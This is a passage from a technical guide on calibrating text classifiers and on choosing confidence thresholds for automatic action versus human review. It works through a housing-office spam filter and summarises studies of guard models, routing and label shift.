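|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 10% | 7.42 | 6.84 | 4.88 |
| Film reviews, all | 4.13 | 3.64 | 3.10 |
| News topics, 10% | 11.37 | 10.18 | 7.51 |
| News topics, all | 9.51 | 8.61 | 7.90 |

The ensembles reduced calibration error by about a third when data was scarce and by about a fifth with all the data. They also slightly raised accuracy on both tasks. Kim and colleagues found that ensembles help less when every member has fitted the training set too closely, because the members then agree too often. This is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose ensembles barely changed T5's ECE on MNLI (from 8.35 to 8.28) and raised it on toxic comments (from 7.74 to 8.46).

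With the full training data, Kim and colleagues got their best overall results by replacing cross-entropy loss with squared error and adding a penalty on confident outputs. ECE on news topics fell from 9.51 to 6.75, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, which takes much less computation, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would remain after that correction.

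### A second model that predicts correctness

Another approach is to train a separate model to judge whether the classifier is right. Chen and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual.
2. Run it on labelled held-out texts and record whether each prediction was right.
3. Drop some of the right predictions, so that right and wrong ones are equally common.
4. Train a second model to predict "right" or "wrong", and use its probability of "right" as the new confidence.

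The second model can use information that the classifier's softmax probability does not capture, so it can change how predictions rank by confidence. Chen and colleagues tried a small network that takes the classifier's internal values as input, and a full T5 model that takes the text and the predicted label. The T5 model requires running a second transformer for every message.

The table shows results on MNLI, where both classifiers were about 86% accurate. All figures are percentages.

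| Classifier and method | ECE | Mean confidence, right | Mean confidence, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, uncorrected | 8.35 | 97 | 84 |
| T5, temperature scaling | 2.75 | 92 | 74 |
| T5, label smoothing | 3.41 | 87 | 77 |
| T5, small predictor | 5.52 | 89 | 89 |
| T5, large predictor | 12.24 | 85 | 46 |
| RoBERTa, uncorrected | 9.50 | 98 | 87 |
| RoBERTa, temperature scaling | 0.90 | 89 | 72 |
| RoBERTa, label smoothing | 4.43 | 88 | 79 |
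| RoBERTa, small predictor | 13.73 | 86 | 86 |
| RoBERTa, large predictor | 18.51 | 81 | 34 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for both classifiers, but it reduced mean confidence in T5's wrong answers only from 84% to 74%. The small predictor lowered T5's ECE, so it would look like an improvement by that measure alone, but it gave right and wrong answers the same average confidence. The large predictor separated right and wrong answers by 39 points for T5 and 47 for RoBERTa, but raised ECE.

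Step 3 may explain much of that higher ECE. The large predictor was trained on data in which half the answers were wrong, so it predicted far more errors than the 14% the classifiers made. Platt scaling on another set with the natural error rate could correct most of this shift without losing the separation.

The same step casts doubt on the small predictor's figures. After training on balanced data, a model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones should output about 50%, but the recorded figures were 86% to 89%. One possible explanation is that each recorded figure was the larger of the model's two probabilities, so a high probability of "wrong" counted as high confidence. If so, the result is little evidence of whether a small predictor can separate the answers.

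The large predictor also requires many labelled errors. For Amazon food reviews, the held-out set had 78,741 texts, while the classifier was trained on 24,000. With that held-out set, the predictor's mean confidence was 77% for right answers and 3% for wrong ones. With the smallest of the three held-out sets, the means were 72% and 39%. An office with tens of thousands of spare labelled messages might gain more by using them to train a better classifier.

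The separation also did not hold under distribution shift. On HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts, the large predictor gave T5's right answers a mean confidence of 81% and its wrong answers 76%. On ANLI, it gave wrong answers a higher mean confidence than right ones, 45% compared with 34%. The uncorrected classifier was also more confident in its wrong answers on ANLI, but by only 3 points.

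Chen and colleagues also trained a single T5 both to classify text and to judge correctness. Teaching it to judge correctness after it had learned to detect toxic comments cut its detection accuracy from 86% to 75%. Training on both tasks together, or alternating between them, avoided the loss.

### Results from 2026

Temperature scaling remains useful for newer encoders. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, Deka (2026) trained encoders to answer biomedical questions with fixed options, such as whether a study supports a claim. Five of them belong to the ModernBERT family, a more recent group that follows BERT's general design. After temperature scaling, these five had ECEs between 4.1% and 4.9% on the tasks they had trained on. Two general language models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, were not trained on these tasks and had ECEs of 8.5% and 9.1% after the same correction.

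Deka used a different temperature for each type of question, with separate values for 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 10, and 11 or more options. This makes sense because, as the ten-topic example shows, a temperature's effect depends on the number of competing options.

The study also shows why other corrections should be compared with temperature scaling. Before temperature scaling, a training recipe that added reinforcement learning to cross-entropy had an ECE of 7.0%, compared with 9.3% for cross-entropy alone. After temperature scaling, the two were nearly the same, at 3.8% and 4.0%. The reinforcement learning recipe was also 3 points less accurate. On tasks absent from training, several of the models were poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

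Temperature scaling works less well for language models used as classifiers. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, calculated each class's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its name, then rescaled the results to add up to 1 across classes. They judged the probabilities by log loss rather than ECE, because a correction can lower ECE while making the probabilities worse overall.

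They found temperature scaling often ineffective for these scores. An affine correction, which adds an offset for each class, was significantly better and sometimes performed about as well as fine-tuning. This is probably because a language model can assign some class names a higher probability whatever the text says. If it assigns "complaints" a higher probability than "repairs" regardless of the text, that label starts with an advantage that no temperature can remove.

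Estienne and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models greatly improved their decisions but left the probabilities worse than they could have been, because the models overfitted the small training sets. Correcting the probabilities with the same examples did not help, since the model already fitted them too well. Splitting the examples between fine-tuning and correction was also suboptimal, because each step had less data. A three-stage procedure that combines the two gave the best results.

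Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, shows how a correction can depend on the data used to fit it. The system used ModernBERT-large to detect AI-generated text. Its fitted temperature was 2.15, which would lower a confidence of 0.98 to 0.86. The network was trained with a loss that rewards ranking AI-generated texts above human-written ones, so there was little reason to expect its raw scores to be good probabilities.

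A second model then adjusted the scaled score, using the uncertainty of three very small BERT classifiers as extra inputs. On the main 2026 competition test, the two corrections together lowered the Brier score from 0.042 to 0.030. The fitting data included texts from the previous year's competition, which may have helped on this test. On a second test with different texts, the corrections raised the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.101, which Thorat attributes to distribution shift. They improved results on seven of 12 other test sets.

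### Choosing a method for each fault

The reliability diagram, AUROC and results for each class show which fault a classifier has. The table matches common faults with methods that can address them.

| What the test shows | Method to try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is too high, or too low, in most bins | Temperature scaling | Several hundred labelled held-out texts |
| One label is more overconfident than another | Platt scaling for two classes, vector scaling or class offsets for more | Enough held-out texts of every class |
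| Confidence is too high in one part of the scale and too low in another | Isotonic regression | Preferably thousands of held-out texts |
| Log loss rises during training while accuracy stays level | Stopping earlier, label smoothing or focal loss | Training again |
| Right and wrong predictions have similar confidence | An ensemble or a large correctness predictor | Several networks, or many labelled errors and a second model |
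| Calibration is good on familiar text but poor on a new source | A new temperature for that source | Labelled texts from the source |

When no labelled texts from the new source are available and accuracy is likely to drop sharply, some evidence supports label smoothing, though it may make calibration worse on familiar text.

When a classifier has several faults, the tester should first deal with those that require training or averaging. Training and averaging change the logits or probabilities, so a temperature chosen beforehand may no longer fit. The housing office therefore needs to find a new temperature every time it retrains the filter, even if the accuracy stays at 83.8%.

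## Deciding which predictions to act on without review

Once the housing office has corrected its filter's confidence, it has to choose which labels to act on automatically. It could act on every label with confidence above 0.9 and have staff check the rest. In the worked example, staff would check 350 of the 1,000 messages and, if they always judged correctly, find 110 of the 162 errors. The office would act on the other 52 errors.

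Office staff review predictions below the confidence threshold, so an error at 0.6 takes up a few minutes of their time, while the same error at 0.97 may lead to a missed payment for a tenant. The errors that do harm are therefore mostly those above the threshold.

### When acting costs less than review

Let p be the probability that a label is right. Acting on the label without review costs (1 − p) × C_error on average, where C_error is the cost of one error. Checking it costs C_review. The office should act when

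(1 − p) × C_error < C_review, which means p > 1 − C_review / C_error.

If an error costs 200 and a review costs 4, the confidence threshold is 1 − 4/200 = 0.98. Of 1,000 predictions at that confidence, 20 should be wrong, at a cost of 4,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost the same. But if only 90% of them are right, the 100 errors cost 20,000, five times as much as reviewing them all.

The formula requires a true probability, so good separation alone is not enough. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which studies thresholds for human review, also assumes calibrated probabilities and recommends checking calibration before choosing a threshold.

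In the filter's top bin, 52 of the 650 predictions are wrong, so acting on all of them costs 10,400, compared with 2,600 for review. The bin's mean confidence of 0.98 wrongly suggests that the two options cost about the same. After temperature scaling with T = 1.6, only messages with an original confidence above about 0.998 would still reach 0.98.

The two kinds of error may also have different costs. If blocking a genuine message costs 200 but delivering a spam message costs 10, the threshold is 0.98 for "spam" and 0.60 for "genuine". Using one threshold for both labels would then either block too many tenants or send too many harmless messages to staff.

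Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss a share m of the errors they check, review prevents only the remaining 1 − m, and the threshold becomes

1 − C_review / ((1 − m) × C_error).

With m = 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.973 because review is worth less. This version still assumes that reviewers never change a correct label.

### How an average hides costly errors

ECE treats a gap of a given size the same at every confidence level. A bin with a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.97 adds at most 0.02 to ECE, but it has three times as many errors as its confidence implies.

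With the costs above, that gap changes which choice is better. At a confidence of 0.99, the office expects to lose 2 per prediction by acting without review, which is less than the 4 a review costs, but it actually loses 6 on average. At 0.70, a two-point gap would not change the decision, because the expected loss would rise from 60 to 64 and the office would review the message either way.

*SafeLens* (2026) describes a video guard, a system that screens videos for harmful content, in which a fast model handles confident cases and passes the rest to a slower one. The fast model's ECE was 0.054, and its gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.031 for predictions with confidence from 0.9 to 1.0. Even with this smaller gap, if the mean confidence in that range were 0.98 and the model were overconfident there, the error rate would be about 5% instead of the expected 2%.

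### The risk–coverage curve

In selective prediction, a system acts on some of a classifier's predictions and passes the rest to a reviewer. Coverage is the share of predictions the system acts on, and selective risk is the error rate among them. To draw a risk–coverage curve, the tester adds predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, and plots selective risk against coverage after each one.

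The table gives points on the filter's curve. The last two columns give the total cost of errors and review, at 4 per review and either 200 or 20 per error.

| Act when confidence is above | Coverage | Errors that take effect | Risk | Cost if an error costs 200 | Cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | 0 | – | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 52 | 8.0% | 11,800 | 2,440 |
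| 0.8 | 79% | 87 | 11.0% | 18,240 | 2,580 |
| 0.7 | 88% | 114 | 13.0% | 23,280 | 2,760 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 142 | 14.9% | 28,600 | 3,040 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 162 | 16.2% | 32,400 | 3,240 |

If an error costs 200, reviewing everything is the cheapest of these options. If it costs 20, the formula gives a threshold of 0.80, and the office would also act on the 0.8–0.9 bin if it used the filter's original confidences. A quarter of those predictions are wrong, so the office would pay 140 more than if it stopped at 0.9. Temperature scaling lowers that bin's confidence to 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the office would review those predictions.

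The office should compare the break-even error rate with the error rate of each group of predictions it adds, not with the risk column, which averages over all the groups included so far. At 20 per error, acting is worthwhile if fewer than 20% of predictions are wrong. Only the top bin, at 8%, meets that condition. The risk at full coverage is below 20%, at 16.2%, only because the top bin lowers the average.

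Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. If errors are spread evenly within each bin, the filter's AURC is about 0.094. Ranking the same predictions at random would give 0.162, and ranking every correct prediction above every error would give 0.014. The average includes levels of coverage that the office would never use, so it can't replace checking the curve near the planned threshold.

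Risk is also uninformative without coverage. *UniGuard* (2026), which tests a guard that acts above a tuned threshold and otherwise defers, warns that a poorly calibrated guard can look strong by accepting only a few easy cases. A filter that acts on 10 messages in 1,000 and gets them all right has zero risk but saves the office almost no work.

#### Similar calibration error, different risk

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general language models as content moderators. Each model decided whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Hu then measured the error rate on the half of the items with the highest confidence, as if a person had reviewed the rest. The table shows results for three of the models.

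| Model | ECE | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.136 | 0.044 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.322 | 0.247 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.173 | 0.084 |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same ECE, but a system that acted on the most confident half of predictions would make over five times as many errors with OLMo. This is partly because OLMo makes more errors overall and partly because its confidence is less useful for finding them. Sending the least confident half to review lowers the error rate on the rest by 23% for OLMo and 68% for Qwen. Hu ran Qwen2.5-32B only once, at mixed numerical precision, and treats its figures as indicative.

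Temperature scaling cut the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it can't change the error rates in the table, because it preserves the order of two-option predictions.

#### When too many predictions share the top score

A low risk limit may leave almost nothing to automate. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on deciding whether students' science answers met a grading criterion, and calculated the largest share of decisions that could be automated with at most 10% errors. Based on the confidence that the models reported in their output, the four larger models could automate an average of 31% of decisions on one dataset, 17% on another and 4% on the third. The three smaller models averaged 9%, 3% and below 1%.

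These graders were right about 70% to 78% of the time, so to meet an error limit of 10%, filtering by confidence had to cut the error rate by more than half, which it rarely did. Of the reported confidence values and token probabilities combined, 86% were above 0.8. A third method asked each model five times and used the share of matching answers as confidence. All five answers matched in about 90% of cases, and a threshold cannot separate predictions with the same score. Average coverage with this method was never above 0.4%.

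AUROC didn't reliably predict coverage either. On one dataset, the larger models' token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC than their reported confidence (0.657 compared with 0.639), but allowed only 20% of decisions to be automated, compared with 31% for reported confidence. AUROC compares right and wrong predictions over the whole confidence range, whereas coverage under a strict risk limit depends on the few errors made with the highest confidence.

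*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found an extreme case, a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and gave scores of zero or one for 99.8% of inputs. When the threshold was set to limit false alarms to 1% of harmless content, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches. If 3% of harmless messages score exactly one, for example, raising the threshold can't remove those false alarms without also removing every detection. A guard that gave only a label had a smoother range of scores and an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

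### How many labels the top of the range needs

A threshold is only as trustworthy as the evidence about the predictions above it. Suppose the office checks n of them and finds no errors. If the true error rate were e, the chance of this result would be (1 − e)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for e gives an upper bound:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n checked predictions contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% statistical confidence. The office therefore needs about 150 checked predictions with no errors to show that the rate is below 2%, the break-even rate in the first cost example, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

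Every error found raises the requirement, as these approximate figures show.

| Errors found | Upper bound | Labels needed for a 2% limit | Labels needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 150 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 240 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 310 | 6,300 |

A filter with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires 3,000 checks without an error. The office should therefore plan for more labels than the minimum, and fix the number in advance instead of adding more until the result looks good.

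All of these labels must be for messages that score above the threshold. If a tenth of messages score that high, the office has to run the filter on 30,000 messages to collect 3,000, but staff need to label only the 3,000. This is much less work than labelling a random sample of all messages large enough to include 3,000 above the threshold.

The bound also requires the office to choose its threshold before looking at the labels. If it tries ten thresholds and keeps one that passes, it has ten chances to accept a bad threshold by luck. Dividing the 5% error allowance by ten restores the guarantee but raises the bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 5,300 labels above each candidate threshold. It is simpler to choose the threshold on one set of messages and test it once on another.

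Labelling mistakes matter more at this level than in an ordinary accuracy test. If staff mislabel 0.5% of messages, 3,000 checks would produce about 15 apparent errors even if the filter were perfect. A second person should read each apparent error before the office counts it. A wrong label can also match a wrong prediction and hide an error, so it is worth rereading a random sample of the apparent successes too. A successful test applies only to messages like the ones tested, and the error rate may change after release.

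### Confident errors in content moderation

Studies count high-confidence errors in different ways, which makes their percentages hard to compare. For the filter at a threshold of 0.9, these three figures all describe the same 52 errors:

- 8.0% of the predictions above the threshold are wrong.
- 5.2% of all predictions are both wrong and above the threshold.
- 32% of the filter's errors are above the threshold.

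The first, the selective risk, is the one to compare with the break-even error rate. The second shows how much harm to expect from a given volume of messages. The third shows how many errors review would miss.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guard models, which decide whether a user's prompt or a language model's response is unsafe. They measured the share of all test examples that each guard misclassified with confidence above 90%, because such errors matter especially in deployed guards. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe content above safe content, but it made substantially more of these confident errors than the researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard.

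An ordinary guard predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe" from the text. LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, assuming first that the text is unsafe and then that it is safe. It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods as the logit for "unsafe". The researchers argue that this makes the model account for the whole text instead of a few suspicious words.

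LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the 13 models, at 8.75%, and the highest was 25.77%. But LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 1.9% on one dataset to 16.0% on another, so a confidence threshold that suits the first dataset could be far too low for the second.

An earlier study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found widespread overconfidence. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. The study plotted the confidence of four guards on one set of prompts, and three of them made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

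Both studies tested WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on four of the same datasets. In all eight comparisons, Liu and colleagues report a higher ECE than Lek and colleagues, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.5. On ToxicChat, for example, WildGuard's ECE is 19.8% in Liu and colleagues' older study and 8.0% in the newer one. Differences in binning, instructions or data preparation could explain the gap. Anyone who plans to use one of these guards should measure its confidence in their own set-up before choosing a threshold.

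The best choice of moderator also depends on how common harmful content is. Hu combines the two kinds of error into one cost:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss,

where π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the share of harmless content that the model flags, Miss is the share of harmful content that it doesn't flag, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B has a false-alarm rate of 9.8% but misses 54.1% of harmful content. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rates are 18.6% and 8.7%.

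If 5% of content is harmful and misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo's weighted error is 0.12 and Qwen's is 0.18, so OLMo is better despite missing more than half of the harmful content. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo's weighted error rises to 0.36 and Qwen's only to 0.22. These figures assume that the system acts on every prediction. With review, the office would apply the same formula to the errors above the threshold.

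### Early exit in BERT

Some systems use confidence to decide how much computation to use. In an early-exit network, a small classifier follows each layer. The network acts on the first prediction with high enough confidence and skips the remaining layers, which serve as the review.

Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, examined confident errors in the 24-layer BERT-large on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. At the fourth layer, the model gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of samples. With an exit threshold of 0.7, it would have stopped on those samples at that layer, if not earlier, and given the wrong answer.

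The full network was 92% accurate on QNLI. If that figure holds for the same samples, at most 8% of them were still wrong at the last layer, so the later layers would have corrected at least a third of these early errors. But 0.7 is a much lower threshold than the 0.9 used in the moderation studies. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier could be wrong on up to 30% of predictions at that level, so the 12% figure alone doesn't prove that the early classifier was miscalibrated.

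Bajpai and Hanawal's remedy is to train a small extra network that estimates how reliable each exit's confidence is. The model stops at an exit only when confidence multiplied by reliability passes the threshold. An algorithm keeps adjusting the threshold during use, choosing among ten values from 0.5 to 1.0. It favours thresholds that give a high product after subtracting a penalty for every layer used.

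On text classification and question answering, this made BERT-large 1.85 times as fast on average. Accuracy on QNLI was 92.4%, slightly above the full network's. However, the algorithm is not given correct answers during use. If the estimate of reliability is too high on unfamiliar text, the threshold will be too low.

### Routing from a small model to a large one

In a routing system, the reviewer is a larger model. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, paired language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same family. They used three model families, three multiple-choice tasks and four languages. They measured confidence as the gap between the small model's two highest probabilities and sent the inputs with the smallest gaps to the larger model.

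The large model also makes errors, so passing it an input helps only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right, and does harm in the reverse case. The researchers therefore calculated an AUROC for how well low confidence identified errors that the large model would correct. They also compared confidence-based routing with sending a random half of the inputs to the large model.

| Task | AUROC for correctable errors | Accuracy gain over random routing, in points |
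|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 |

On the third task, confidence was almost useless for deciding which predictions to act on. Among the fifth of inputs with the highest confidence, the small models were wrong on 63%, 77% and 86%. The 86% was for Llama 3.2, which was wrong on about 85% of all inputs, so its most confident answers were no better than the rest. The larger models corrected only 16% to 22% of these confident errors. A lower threshold for acting without review would have made the results worse, but a higher one would have helped little, because the larger models that reviewed the predictions were usually wrong too.

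Confidence was most useful in topic classification, the task closest to the housing office's work. All the models were small by current standards, so their error rates don't apply to larger systems.

The study's timing results are also relevant to the cost formula, which assumes every review costs the same. Sending a quarter of inputs to the larger model saved 28% to 58% of processing time compared with using it for everything. Sending half saved 1% to 32%, partly because the low-confidence inputs could be disproportionately long. Human review may have the same problem if low-confidence messages take longer to read.

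A single threshold can also treat groups differently. When half of all inputs went to the larger model, the share sent differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. English inputs were sent least often, 44% of the time on average. Giving each language the same quota raised average accuracy in English from 61.1% to 62.5%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. If tenants write in several languages, the office should calculate coverage and risk for each language.

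### Language models judging their own answers

Some systems have a language model check its own work and act on the result if its stated confidence is high. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 models on mathematics, factual and commonsense questions. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. A choice counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of three other language models.

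Among the cases where all three judges agreed, 38% of choices with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong. Over all 17,420 choices, mean confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct choices than for incorrect ones, and in 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset it was higher for the incorrect ones. When confidence differs this little between correct and incorrect choices, acting only on those above a threshold barely reduces the risk of error.

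The 38% error rate compares with 50% for choosing at random between two solutions, and most of the models were generally not far above chance. A "wrong" choice would also do no harm if both solutions were right. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, except Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024, whose size is not public, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Choosing a model by its average calibration error (ECE) can favour the wrong one. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest ECE in the comparison, 0.199. About 54% of its choices were well calibrated, with a confidence near 0.5 and an accuracy of 49%. Another 44% had a confidence of about 0.985, and 42% of those were wrong. The first group lowered the ECE, but a system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would act only on the second.

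Woo and colleagues report that this model also had the best Brier score, at 0.049. That can't be the usual score for individual predictions, which would be about 0.31 with these figures and would have revealed the problem.

### Clinical text

Jagannatha and Yu (2020) argued in *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing* that language systems in healthcare need calibrated confidence so that users can tell when not to trust a prediction. They tested BERT-type models on tasks that included finding medical terms in clinical notes.

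Platt scaling left an ECE of 4.0% on the clinical notes. The researchers then trained decision trees to predict whether each extracted term was right, using more information, such as the length of the term and how much the model's probability varied over ten dropout runs. This lowered the ECE to 2.1%.

An average calibration error of two percentage points may be small enough for sorting notes by priority. It doesn't justify acting on every term with a confidence of 0.99, because a two-point gap at that level would triple the error rate from 1% to 3%. The brain MRI study described earlier tested a deferral rule directly and found no threshold that kept errors to 5%.

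### When people review every output

If a clinician or moderator checks every output, no prediction is acted on without review, so coverage is zero and an error takes effect only if the reviewer also misses it. Calibration is then less important than accuracy, provided that reviewers judge each case independently and use confidence at most to decide which cases to read first.

Review is a weaker safeguard if reviewers see the confidence and rely on it. If staff check all 650 messages in the filter's top bin and miss 5% of the 52 errors, two or three take effect. If they skim because they see a confidence of 0.98, and miss half the errors, 26 take effect, even though the office has paid for 650 reviews.

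The studies above don't show how often this happens. The moderation, routing and grading studies simulated review by removing low-confidence cases or substituting another model's answers. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* assumes that reviewers are always right, to separate the effects of the threshold from those of reviewers' mistakes.

The office can test for itself whether showing reviewers the filter's confidence weakens their review. It could show the confidence to a random half of its reviewers, hide it from the others, and include messages whose correct labels it already knows. If the reviewers who see the confidence miss more of the filter's confident errors, showing it is weakening the review.

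## Finding confident errors that the test set misses

Suppose the housing office tests its threshold and finds that almost all automatic blocks are correct. That result holds only while new messages resemble the tested ones. Even then, the test may have missed a rare kind of message that the filter always gets wrong, so the office needs to search for such errors before release and keep checking afterwards.

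### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift can take three forms, which call for different remedies.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example at the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies (label shift) | The kinds of text within each class | The office connects a second inbox that gets the same kinds of message but much less spam |
| Inputs (covariate shift) | The chance that a given text is spam | More tenants write by text message instead of email |
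| The meaning of the labels (concept drift) | Often the texts themselves | The office decides that adverts from local builders now count as spam |

A change in the mix of inputs can raise the error rate even though no individual message has become more or less likely to be spam. Suppose the filter gives 1,000 test messages a confidence of 0.95 and labels 950 of them correctly. The 1,000 messages consist of 900 emails, of which it labels 97% correctly, and 100 text messages, of which it labels 77% correctly. If text messages grow to half of this group, accuracy at 0.95 falls to 87%. The filter was calibrated for the original mixture, but not for emails or text messages separately.

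If the office knows the new shares, it can calculate the 87% from its old labels by giving text messages more weight. This doesn't work for a kind of message that was absent from the test. It also fails under concept drift, because the old labels no longer apply.

### Correcting for a change in class frequencies

Suppose the office calibrated its filter on 2,000 messages, half of them spam. For simplicity, assume the filter gives every message a spam probability of either 0.95 or 0.05. It gives 0.95 to 950 of the 1,000 spam messages and to 50 of the 1,000 genuine ones, so 95% of the messages at 0.95 are spam.

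The office then connects an inbox where only 5% of messages are spam. Of the next 2,000 messages, 100 are spam and 1,900 are genuine. The filter still gives a score of 0.95 to 95% of the spam (95 messages) and 5% of the genuine messages (also 95), so only half of the messages with that score are now spam.

The usual calibration measures would not detect the problem. The filter's "genuine" labels have become more reliable, with 1,805 of 1,810 correct, so it is still right on 95% of all messages, which matches its confidence of 0.95. Its pooled ECE is therefore still zero, although half of the messages it blocks are genuine.

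The correction uses odds, which are the probability of spam divided by the probability of "genuine":

new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds).

A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19. The class odds have fallen from 1 to 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, so the corrected odds are 19 × 1/19 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5. For a filter with a full range of scores, a corrected probability of 0.95 would require an original probability of about 0.997. With more than two classes, the office would multiply each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

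This correction subtracts 2.94 from the gap between the spam and "genuine" logits. Platt scaling can do this with its offset, but temperature scaling can't, because it only multiplies the gap by a constant.

The correction assumes that the texts within each class have not changed. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) illustrates this with a disease outbreak, which changes how many people are ill but not the symptoms of the disease. The assumption would fail at the office if the second inbox attracted a different kind of spam.

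#### Estimating the new class shares

The office may not know how much spam the new inbox receives. Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 that estimates this from unlabelled messages:

1. Start with the old class shares.
2. Correct every message's probabilities using the current estimate of the new shares.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

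In the example, the estimated share of spam goes from 50% to 13.6%, 7.9%, 6.3% and 5.6%, and eventually settles at 5%.

This works because the example's probabilities were calibrated on the old data. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling often left real classifiers predicting some classes too often, and that adding an offset for each class before estimating gave better results. They also recommend using the classifier's average prediction on held-out data as the old class shares. Otherwise, a biased classifier can produce an apparent change in class shares when there has been none.

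In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) resampled five labelled datasets to test the effect of changing class frequencies. For each classifier, they set a threshold that accepted 80% of the development examples. Under moderate shifts, the error rate among predictions above this threshold changed little on average. It moved by at most 0.3 percentage points for DeBERTa, a fine-tuned transformer, and rose from 3.1% to 3.9% for Jev when classifying question types.

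These averages combine 200 random shifts and all labels, so they can hide a large rise in errors for one label or one shift. Some classifiers were already overconfident before any shift, which was a bigger problem. On hate speech, DeBERTa was right on only 84.2% of the predictions it made with at least 0.9 confidence.

The same study shows why calibration should come before the class-frequency correction. Under shift, Jev's ECE on hate speech averaged 0.271. Correcting for class frequencies without labels lowered it only to 0.254, whereas recalibrating on labelled data before making that correction lowered it to 0.071.

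### Why confident errors cluster

Confident errors often occur in groups because they share a cause. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the classes perfectly in training, so the classifier can learn to rely on it and then confidently label every white dog a cat. A spam filter can similarly learn to rely on a phrase such as "payment link".

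A random sample can easily miss a small cluster. Suppose 0.2% of the office's messages come from tenants who forward a bank's payment confirmation, and the filter confidently labels all of them spam. A test set of 1,000 messages would contain two of these on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. Even two would be hard to notice among the filter's 52 errors with confidence above 0.9. At 10,000 messages a month, the filter would block about 20 such confirmations.

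Random sampling is even less efficient when the important class is rare. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, consider a classifier that looks for hate speech, which they put at less than 0.1% of web pages. If the classifier is 95% accurate on each class, a person would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed. About 1,000 of those pages would be harmless but wrongly flagged.

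Checking the least confident predictions finds more errors per hour of work, but it misses confident errors. Researchers call these "unknown unknowns" because reviewers can't detect them from the classifier's own scores.

### Test sets and rewordings

The simplest way to look for such clusters is to test on data that differs from the training data in a known way. The office could hold back all messages from one housing estate, in one language or from the most recent month, then measure the error rate in each group among predictions with confidence above the threshold. HANS, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier, is a more targeted test because it was designed to expose models that rely on particular shortcuts.

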